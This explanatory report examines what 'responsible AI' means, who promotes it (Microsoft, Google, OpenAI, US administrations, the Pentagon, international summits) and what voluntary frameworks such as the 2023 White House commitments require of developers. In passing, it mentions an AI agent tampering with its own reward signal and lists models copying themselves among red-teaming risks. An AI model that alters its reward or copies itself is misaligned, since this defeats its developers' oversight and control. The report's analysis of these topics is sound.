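# Responsible AI in the 2020s: what it means, who promotes it, and whether voluntary frameworks constrain developers

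## What does "responsible AI" mean?

"Responsible AI" is the term companies, governments and researchers use for their efforts to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) in line with stated values such as fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. The term also covers the policies, teams and tools that organisations set up to act on those values, such as an internal review board or software that checks a model for bias. Most of this activity is based on voluntary frameworks, which are principles, commitments or procedures that developers adopt without being legally required to.

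The word "responsible" has no settled meaning. A company that promises responsible AI may be promising to explain its decisions, pay for damage, follow a procedure, or teach its customers to be cautious. These promises differ a good deal in what they require of the company and how easily an outsider can check them.

### Where the term comes from

The term "responsible AI" comes partly from European research policy. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) recounts how responsible research and innovation (RRI) gained prominence with Horizon 2020, the European Commission's research funding programme, which began in 2014. The central idea of RRI is that researchers should work with the rest of society throughout a project, so that both the work and its results fit what people value and need.

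Responsible research and innovation (RRI) has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. For a hospital laboratory that wants to build a program for ranking patients on a waiting list, anticipation means asking at the outset whom the ranking could harm. Reflexivity means that the researchers examine their own aims, including whether the hospital needs a ranking. Inclusion brings patients and nurses into the discussion, and responsiveness requires the laboratory to change the project if they object to it. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2013) sets out much the same four dimensions under slightly different names. It also states that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice", so the term was vague before it was applied to AI.

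Reyes-Cruz and colleagues treat responsible AI as responsible research and innovation (RRI) applied to one technology. They work at British universities, where research funders encourage and sometimes require RRI, and they acknowledge that the idea may be less familiar outside Europe. Its influence is therefore probably clearer in European academic writing than in an American software company's policy. The literature they reviewed concentrates on developing and deploying systems more than on the public involvement that RRI calls for. They also ask whether such a reflective method can work at the speed of AI development.

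The other source is the many ethics principles that companies, governments and professional bodies published between about 2016 and 2019. These were short, general statements of the values AI should respect. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 of these documents in 2019, and Reyes-Cruz and colleagues take that survey as a starting point. Five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all of them. The sample leaned heavily towards rich countries, and more than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain.

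The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. They differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. For example, many issuers wrote of "responsible AI", but few defined it. Some wanted people to act with integrity or to settle legal liability in advance, while others wanted attention to the underlying causes of harm. They held different parties responsible, including developers, designers, institutions and whole industries, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable as a person is.

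Academic definitions also vary. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises a scheme by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum that lists accountability, responsibility and transparency as separate principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had instead counted accountability and liability as parts of responsibility. In Dignum's scheme, accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions to the people they affect. Responsibility falls on the developers and organisations behind a system, who must build legal and moral values into it at every stage. Transparency is the need to be able to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions.

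### Several meanings for one word

By the 2020s the field had produced enough literature reviews for Reyes-Cruz and colleagues to conduct an umbrella review, which is a review of reviews. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed reviews on responsibility and AI, published from 2013 to May 2024, and found 555 papers after removing duplicates. Reading titles and abstracts left 149 papers, reading parts of each left 25, and reading those in full left 12. Five of the 12 never define responsible AI or explain what responsibility means in connection with AI, and all 12 are written as if the reader already knew.

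Twelve reviews is a small sample, and their subjects vary widely, including dentistry, auditing and playful ways of teaching AI to children. The search terms also excluded papers that use only the term "machine learning", and the team noticed that the remaining reviews hardly covered technical methods for fairness or explanation. The sample is therefore better evidence about academics in applied fields than about engineers. However, a separate count supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Definition of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) examined 254 papers on AI ethics, trust, explanation and privacy, and found only five that set out what makes AI responsible.

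Reyes-Cruz and colleagues distinguish five meanings among authors who explain what they mean by "responsible." Suppose a clinic installs a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to a patient.

- For authors who equate responsibility with accountability, the issue is who answers for the mistake: the developer, the clinic or the doctor. Legal liability is one form of this, alongside ethical, technical and societal forms.
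- Authors who have an organisation's social responsibility in mind ask whether the company weighed the benefits of selling to clinics against the possible harm.
- If responsible AI is a body of good practice, the thing to establish is whether the developer tested the product on medical questions and arranged for a person to oversee it.
- Some authors are mainly concerned with responsible use, and so with whether the clinic's staff understood the chatbot and checked its answer.
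- The remaining sense concerns motive, that is, the personal, professional or outside incentives that lead anyone to follow the recommended principles.

A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by following every recommended practice but refusing to compensate the patient. Talk of responsible use is especially convenient for developers because it moves part of the burden to customers. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues often found the phrase "using AI responsibly" with little or no explanation of what users should do.

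They also object to the term's grammar, because "responsible AI" suggests that the software bears the responsibility. They would prefer something like "AI made responsibly". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that society can hold people responsible and impose social and legal consequences on them, but that this does not carry over to AI agents in the same way. Both views place responsibility with people or organisations.

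### A proposed definition, and what it leaves out

Göllner and colleagues tried to supply the missing definition. In December 2021 they searched for papers from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned AI, privacy, and at least one of ethics, explanation or trust. They kept 254 of 10,313 papers. Only five of these described responsible AI directly, so the team added definitions of trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI, which they treated as close equivalents. They compared the vocabulary of the four groups and found eight terms in all of them: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency. The team then grouped fairness and accountability under ethics, merged transparency with explainability, and reclassified trust as an outcome of responsible AI.

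Under one definition, responsible AI is human-centred and secures users' trust through ethical decision-making. Its decisions must be fair, accountable, unbiased, well-intentioned, non-discriminating and consistent with society's laws and norms. It must be able to explain automated decisions to users and always preserve their privacy through a secure implementation.

This definition works well for software that makes decisions about individuals, such as whether an applicant gets insurance. It excludes models that nobody can explain to the applicant, however accurate they are, and explainable models that discriminate. Many commercial systems would fail at least one of these requirements.

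The definition covers other cases poorly. Safety was one of the eight shared terms, but the word does not appear in the final definition, and Göllner and colleagues use "secure" to mean the protection of data. A chatbot that gives a user working instructions for a weapon would fail, if at all, only under the loose clauses about good intentions and society's laws. The definition makes little mention of people who are not users, such as passers-by recorded by a camera or workers who label training data. It also requires nothing of developers as such, and does not mention testing before release, publishing results or cancelling a product. The team's later discussion does, however, describe responsible AI as a continuing process and include the people who maintain the system.

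Privacy is prominent among the shared terms partly because every paper had to mention it to enter the sample. The screening also removed papers that discussed AI in the context of robotics or autonomous driving, where physical safety would have received more attention. The search took place about a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose chatbots a mass product.

The definition is also difficult to apply because it requires a system to meet every criterion at once. Göllner and colleagues concede that methods for explaining a model can leak private information, and a country's laws or norms may discriminate. Read strictly, the definition may not fit any existing system. It is more useful as a list of things to examine than as a way to separate responsible AI from irresponsible AI.

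*A Systematic Review of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Principles and Practice* (2025), which draws on 553 papers, applies the term more broadly, to designing, developing, deploying and adopting AI in ways that minimise risks to people, society and the environment while keeping to human values and social norms. This definition covers bystanders and the developer's conduct, but because "minimise" sets no threshold, almost any developer can claim to be minimising risk. A much narrower definition, quoted in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026), requires a system's design, development and use to be open to audit and accountability under the specifications and regulation that apply in its field. An auditor could apply this definition, but it requires less in fields with few rules.

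*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to whole countries. Its 38 indicators cover labour and skills, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, safety, and governments' own use of AI. A country's score is weak evidence of what any one company does.

### Ethical AI, trustworthy AI and AI safety

Many writers use responsible AI, ethical AI and trustworthy AI interchangeably. When they distinguish the terms, ethical AI usually concerns whether decisions and practices conform to ethical principles. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, responsible AI concerns the conditions under which people develop, deploy and use a system, including who must answer for the consequences.

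In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) uses "responsible AI" to refer to internal processes and "trustworthy AI" to refer to real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify. It compares this to buying a car. The manufacturer may follow every good practice in the factory, but buyers rely on safety standards, tests and accident records rather than the dealer's word.

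The distinction between process and outcome suits their argument for independent certification of AI systems, since certifiers would check whether a company's process achieved the outcome. It is also useful beyond that argument, because a company can describe its internal process truthfully and at length without giving evidence that its product is safe.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses responsible AI as an umbrella term for AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is a research field concerned with keeping AI systems reliable and under control, including systems more capable than today's. Of the 3,555 papers the study examined, about half from each field, it classified 95.4% as not engaging in any depth with the other field. Facial recognition and the lack of any recourse against automated decisions came up almost only in the ethics papers. Tampering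 with an AI agent's reward signal, the score that training teaches it to maximise, came up mostly in the safety papers.

That percentage depends on scores that a language model gave each paper. The researchers checked a subset by hand, and reached substantial agreement with the model's scores only after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. The ethics papers also came from just two conferences. Even with a wide margin of error, however, disengagement would be the norm. Researchers in both fields still share concerns about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance.

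A police force might buy a face-matching system from a vendor that has followed its own review procedure, so the product counts as responsible AI in the sense of internal process. If an independent laboratory has confirmed that the system is equally accurate for all groups, it also partly meets the standard for trustworthy AI, though Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also want evidence of good outcomes for the people it affects. Researchers in AI ethics would object that people who are wrongly matched cannot appeal and that nobody in the database agreed to be there. AI safety researchers, to judge from the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, would have little to say about this case and much more about an experimental agent that learns to alter its own reward signal, even if it has not yet wronged anyone.

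In their technical documents, AI companies tend to write more about safety than responsibility. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) counts 184 uses of "safety" and "safe" in documents from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, against 12 of "responsible" and related words. These counts don't measure how the companies behave, but anyone who looks for a developer's promises only under "responsible AI" will miss many of them.

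### What counts as a constraint

Whatever it is called, a commitment constrains a developer when it changes what the developer does or refrains from doing. This can happen at four levels, as a developer may disclose more, add a procedure, delay or restrict a release, or give something up altogether. *A Systematic Review of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Principles and Practice* lists several of these steps as parts of responsible development: testing for safety, assessing social impact before release, delaying a release until the developer has reduced the risks, and being willing to abandon a project.

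The steps alone do not show that a commitment constrains a developer, because the developer may take any of them for other reasons. At each level, the test is to compare what the developer did with what it would have done if it had never made the commitment. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Level | What the developer does | A constraint if, without the commitment, | No constraint if |
|---|---|---|---|
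| Disclose more | Publishes the results of its safety tests | it would have kept them private | it already published such results |
| Add a procedure | Hires outsiders for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model fail or cause harm | it would have skipped the exercise | its large customers insisted on it anyway |
| Delay or restrict a release | Holds a finished model back for two months | it would have launched on time | it lacked the computers to run the model |
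| Give something up | Turns down a profitable contract | it would have signed | its engineers could not have done the work |

The levels run roughly from least to most burdensome for a company, with exceptions. Disclosure, for example, can harm a company more than a short delay. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm which documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who may sue it information they can use against it, while a rival that says little avoids the risk.

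Nobody can observe what a company would have done if it had made no promise, so evidence that the promise changed its conduct is always indirect. The strongest evidence would be an internal record showing that managers reversed a decision because of the commitment. Without such a record, researchers can compare a company's conduct before and after the promise, or compare companies that made the promise with similar ones that did not. Both comparisons can mislead, because market pressure, liability law, regulation and internal motives also affect whether organisations adopt responsible practices, and several of these may change in the same year as the promise. Companies that sign up may also have been more careful already.

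The test can also miss real constraints. A commitment may stop a proposal before any outsider hears of it. A promise to continue an existing practice changes nothing when the company signs it, but it may bind the company later, when money is short and a manager wants to drop the practice.

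## Who promotes responsible AI, and why?

Technology companies, governments, international bodies, armed forces, consultancies, academics and campaigners all promote responsible AI. The term is loose enough for them to use it for different purposes. A software company wants customers to trust its products, a government may want to protect workers or gain a military advantage, and a consultancy wants to sell advice.

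### Companies that build and sell AI

Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, and has published a yearly *Responsible AI Transparency Report* since May 2024. The report describes six principles as the "north star" of the company's approach to governing AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

Microsoft is open about its commercial interest in responsible AI. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Hutson and Crampton (2025) write of "building AI technologies that people trust" and add that customers and partners are eager to learn how Microsoft has scaled up its own programme. Microsoft sells much of its AI to organisations, and a bank or hospital that fears a scandal will be slow to buy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) also lists work with a less obvious commercial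 benefit, such as training for older adults affected by AI-enabled fraud and a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, Microsoft attributes its recent investments to five market trends, including faster adoption of AI and rising misuse. Concern about either sales or harm could explain that list.

Google began promoting responsible AI partly under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and that June the company published its AI Principles. Google needed to keep engineers whom its rivals would gladly hire, a reason that had little to do with customers. The principles included a pledge on weapons, which Google has since dropped, and the 2025 version puts "responsible development and deployment" alongside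 "bold innovation".

Companies also promote the term jointly. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the "safe and responsible development" of the most capable models. Five days earlier, the same four had been among the seven companies covered by the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The members share an interest in safety standards because a serious accident at one company could bring lawsuits and regulation for all of them. An association also lets them present governments with a single position on what those standards should be.

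### "Ethics" and "safety" at OpenAI

The most detailed evidence of frontier developers' preference for the word "safety" concerns OpenAI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) tracks the company's public vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025, using 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website and 180 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. The researchers grouped related words, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", into 75 concepts and counted how often each appeared per year. They then used software to cluster short phrases by meaning. They also read the items that mentioned ethics to see how the word was used.

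Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. Eleven used it once, and none used it more than three times. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. A larger share of the publications, 31 of 180 (17.2%), mentioned ethics, though usually in passing. Two of the three that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such collaborations give the company more reason to discuss ethics explicitly.

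The yearly counts for the website include the following:

| Word group | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment (keeping AI in line with human intent) | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

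These are raw counts, so part of the rise after 2022 may only reflect OpenAI publishing more. Comparisons within a year are more reliable, and in 2024 "safety" outnumbered "ethics" by nearly 100 to 1. The ethics row is probably a slight undercount, though correcting it would not change the overall pattern. It totals 16 across the whole period, while the researchers' own reading of the articles implies at least 21 uses.

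Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and alignment. Word counts from OpenAI's website support this only in part, because the site didn't mention ethics before 2019 and so had little ethical vocabulary to absorb. The use of "safety" did change. In 2019 many uses referred to Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing AI, whereas by 2023 and 2024 the word appeared with risk, governance and committees. The use of "policy" changed even more. The word peaked at 143 uses in 2017, when it mostly meant the rule a trained program follows to pick its next action, and returned later in phrases such as "usage policy".

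The website's labels are also a poor guide to its content. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

The researchers conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, meaning that it used ethical language to look responsible without changing its conduct to match. Their evidence is not enough to support this conclusion because they studied only language, and they call for further research to compare companies' statements with their practices. An article about privacy or biased outputs can also address an ethical problem without calling it one. A company that hardly mentions ethics is also an odd example of ethics washing, unless talk of safety serves the same purpose.

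Their account of who benefits from the vocabulary is more useful. They argue that emphasizing safety and alignment helped OpenAI win over technical teams, investors and partners, and that it gave more standing to engineers and compliance staff and less to social scientists and the people the technology affects. Word counts cannot prove this account, but it plausibly explains why a frontier developer would choose one term over another.

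### Advisers, international bodies and critics

Large consultancies such as PwC and Accenture sell responsible AI services, helping clients write policies, list the AI systems they use and prepare for audits. Demand for this work grows when clients fear regulation or embarrassment, whether or not the work prevents any harm. Auditors also gain if outside checks become normal, so they have a motive to exaggerate the need for checks, though the need may be real.

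Organisations' statements on joining a US government consortium on AI safety show similar interests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, runs the consortium and published the statements. Alteryx, a data-analysis software company, presented membership as putting its "commitment to responsible AI into practice". Elizabeth Barnes, the head of METR, which evaluates AI models, welcomed the effort to advance the science of evaluation. She may well be right that the science needs advancing, but METR also has an interest in that work.

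International bodies mostly supply shared language. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation on the "ethics" of AI that puts more weight on human rights and dignity. Neither body can fine companies or otherwise enforce rules on AI, but both can give governments common definitions to borrow. This gives the bodies a role in the field and spares companies from facing a different vocabulary in every country.

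Academics develop many of the definitions and tools of responsible AI, and research funders reward them for it. Academics are also among the term's main critics. Campaigners find the term useful because they can quote a company's published promise when the company breaks it, though many would prefer a law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and would not accept assurances that armed forces will use them responsibly instead.

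### A political dispute in Washington

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave "responsible" a broad social meaning. Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, disempower workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. He wrote that responsible development and use "require a commitment to supporting American workers", including a say for them through collective bargaining. He also blamed systems "deployed irresponsibly" for deepening existing inequities, and promised to hold developers to standards against unlawful discrimination.

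The order also called for testing against biological and cyber threats, and presented "responsible innovation" as a way for the United States to lead in the technology. The administration described companies' voluntary commitments of that year as a critical step towards responsible AI, and in September 2023 the White House called them an "important bridge to government action".

President Donald Trump revoked the order after returning to office in January 2025. The next month, at an international summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation, and the United States refused to sign a declaration in favour of responsible AI development. Britain did not sign either (Fortune, 2025). Days later the British government also retreated from the broader meaning of responsible AI, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and saying that it would no longer work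 on bias or disinformation.

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. On the same day, Trump signed an order barring federal contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The order counts DEI and critical race theory as examples of such bias, according to Michigan Public (2025). Trump said the government would deal only with AI that "pursues truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Earlier ethics principles had usually used "fairness" to mean avoiding discrimination against groups of people, but Trump used it to mean freedom from political slant and treated efforts to promote diversity as a form of slant.

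A critic at Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked whether developers who try to reduce well-documented discrimination in hiring or health care would now lose federal contracts for being too "woke". The administration argues that AI bought with public money should reflect the truth and leave out "social engineering agendas", and few people would want a government chatbot to take sides. But someone must decide which answers are neutral. Both administrations tried to influence the values in AI systems but disagreed about which ones to include.

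The Trump administration has kept some of the technical work on responsible AI, and sometimes the phrase itself. The same Action Plan told the Pentagon to "continue to refine" its Responsible AI frameworks and toolkits. NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started with more than 280 organisations, was renamed the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. NIST says the consortium will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, but will still work on testing methods and is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Work on reliability and weapons risks has survived the change of government better than work on inequality. The administration has also continued to seek voluntary promises. When companies signed its accord in September 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and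 police yourselves".

### What the Pentagon means by it

The American military has used "responsible AI" in two quite different senses. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) sets out the first, in which AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in and out of combat.

The "responsible" principle applied to personnel, who had to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Under the other four principles, the department promised to reduce unintended bias, ensure that staff understood the technology, test systems for defined uses throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. The principles did not rule out any type of weapon, and the department could decide how much judgment was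 "appropriate".

Military advantage was part of the case for the Pentagon's AI principles from the beginning. The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Fox 5 NY's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence*. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the board argued that a competitive advantage in AI was essential to national security, then recommended the principles. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, appealed to the values of a free society, but also predicted that the nation that successfully implemented AI principles would "lead in AI for many years". The department was then preparing to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).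 After Project Maven, it may also have hoped to reassure engineers who were reluctant to work with the military.

The second sense appears in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January 2026. One paragraph has the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memo gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity as a main criterion for buying models, and 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to AI service contracts.

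Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to remove. The memo is less explicit, since its passage on blockers covers data sharing, permission to operate systems, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and it treats responsible AI separately. It does not mention or repeal the 2020 principles.

Even so, it leaves them in a weak position. It directs officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls on staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier promise of testing throughout a system's life.

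The change matters to developers as well as soldiers. A company's usage policy is a voluntary framework, because the company itself decides what customers may do with its models. "Responsible" described a duty of Pentagon staff in 2020, but in 2026 it became a reason for suppliers to remove restrictions they had chosen to impose. A serious argument for this is that in a democracy, the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces act, and a private vendor should not have a veto. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and lawmakers have written few rules specifically for military AI.

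### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International summits show a similar change of emphasis. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government. They agreed that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also said that the developers of these models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The declaration mentioned fairness, privacy and bias too, but its programme of work focused on the risks from these models.

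The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", but does not use the words "responsible", "safety" or "risk". Most of the text concerns access to computing and data, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration when the summit closed, and it contained no concrete commitments. The ministry's list of endorsing countries has since grown to 90.

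The United States signed this time. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, noted that the text closely fits the Trump administration's position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, recalled at the summit that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". But China, Iran and Russia also signed, and a text acceptable to so many governments probably leaves out anything one of them would refuse. Safety still had a place at the event, as India's government also announced a separate set of voluntary commitments on frontier AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

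American pressure is only part of the explanation, because India had its own priorities. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit phrase meaning "welfare for all, happiness of all", and argues that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. India has many people and relatively little of the world's computing power, so it is in obvious danger of being left out. India has also used the language of responsible AI. In 2021 NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, published *Principles for Responsible AI*, which are grounded in the Indian constitution and cover safety, equality, privacy and accountability. The New Delhi declaration therefore reflects a choice of emphasis for one occasion rather than India's whole view.

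### Two readings of the companies' support

On one reading, companies promote responsible AI because they want to avoid causing harm. A dangerous product can lose them customers and bring lawsuits, and many of their employees care about the consequences of their work. Wilfley and colleagues, who are critical of the industry overall, acknowledge that company programmes have produced useful things, including bias audits, standard documentation for models, incident logs and review boards. Shared standards can also help a careful company that fears being outcompeted by a careless one.

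The other reading is that companies promote responsible AI to shape the rules or avoid them. A voluntary promise may persuade legislators that they do not need to act. If they act anyway, the promise can serve as a template for a law that requires only what the company already does. Wilfley and colleagues cite scholars who warn that publishing an ethics statement can take the place of real accountability. Others in the same literature observe that companies favour words such as "safety" and "trust" over talk of justice, which is more disruptive inside an organisation.

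Much of the available evidence fits both readings. The companies made their 2023 commitments while the White House was drafting an executive order and promising to pursue legislation, which gave them a strong reason to appear cooperative. But the White House had asked for the commitments and presented them as a step towards government action, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the companies' motives.

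A better test of companies' motives is what they do when the threat of regulation recedes, as it did at federal level in the United States in 2025. A company that had acted only to keep American regulators away would then have less reason to continue. Microsoft still publishes its yearly responsible AI report, which is mild evidence that it had other motives. Those may be legal or commercial, since Microsoft also sells in Europe, where an AI law applies, and its customers still ask for reassurance.

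Another test of a company's motives is how it responds to a bill that would make its own promises compulsory. If it lobbies in private against rules it praises in public, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation for those promises. But a company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, and a large company may support one because it can bear compliance costs that would cripple a small rival. Outsiders would therefore need to see which clauses the company tried to change.

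Here too, internal records would be the strongest evidence. They could show whether the responsible AI staff can stop a launch, whether the company cuts their budget after a bad quarter, and whether it takes the same care in countries where no regulator or journalist is watching. Companies seldom release such records voluntarily.

Knowing why a company made a promise would not show whether the promise constrains it. A company that signs to please a senator may find that its employees and customers expect it to keep its word, while one that signs in good faith may break its promise as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

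## What do the voluntary frameworks ask developers to do?

Apart from laws and companies' own policies, six main texts set out how AI developers should behave. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework. That July the White House announced eight commitments by leading AI companies, and in October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two newest texts are from 2026. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is part of the White House accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, and a British foundation published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December.

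None of the six frameworks carries a penalty, but they differ in what they call for. Some call for actions that an outsider could confirm, such as hiring an auditor. Others call for values, such as prudence, that a company can claim to honour whatever it does.

| Text | Who is bound | What act | How precisely | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Nobody; any organisation may use it | Identify, measure and manage risks | Many detailed steps, but no set level of acceptable risk | The organisation, or an assessor it invites | No penalty |
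| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that joined, mostly for new and unusually powerful models | Test, secure, label and report on models | Names the risks to test for, but no pass mark | Nobody, except readers of the companies' reports | No penalty |
| G7 code, 2023 | Developers of the most advanced systems that choose to follow it | Eleven actions, from testing to protecting data | Low; much depends on what is "appropriate" | The OECD publishes companies' own answers | No penalty |
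| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Set limits for severe risk and stay within them | Firm about the result, but each company sets its limits | The company, with outsiders if it wants them | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | Clear about structure, vague about standards | An auditor that the company hires | No penalty; "morally binding" |
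| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Nobody by signature | Respect ten general values | Low | Nobody | No penalty |

### The commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts;
- work towards sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
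- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who holds them to run a model;
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are unsuitable for;
- prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

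The promise about model weights is one of the easiest to check. A company must restrict access to employees whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats, so an auditor with a list of accounts could check much of this in a day. The red-teaming promise lists risks to look for, including help with biological weapons, hacking, a model's ability to copy itself, and discrimination, but it does not set a result that a model must achieve. One of the vaguest promises is that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what would break it.

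The labelling promise covers sound and images but not text, and it excludes anything people can easily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice. It applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermark or other marking method. There is no deadline for developing one, so a company that takes longer is exempt for longer.

A separate scope clause limits the commitments much more. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. The promises on testing and reporting therefore did not cover the chatbots that the public was using in July 2023, or any software that does not generate content, such as a program that scores loan applicants.

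The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, practically every leading model released since then is covered. If the frontier moves as technology improves, only a model more powerful than all existing ones is covered, and a company that launches the world's second most powerful model has no obligation to red-team it. The named examples favour the fixed date, but the wording is inconclusive. Under either reading, the red-teaming promise applies to "major public releases", which excludes models that a company uses only internally.

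The companies "intend" their commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause does not specify which country's regulations count or how much they must overlap with the commitments, and nobody has the authority to decide. A company could therefore argue that a law in Europe or California has already released it. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not settle whether the commitments still apply, because they predate the order and were never part of it.

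The largest gap is between the introduction and the commitments. In the introduction, the White House says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them. None of the eight commitments repeats this. The companies promised to look for dangers and report what they found, but they did not promise to hold back a model that did badly.

### Guidance, a code and risk thresholds

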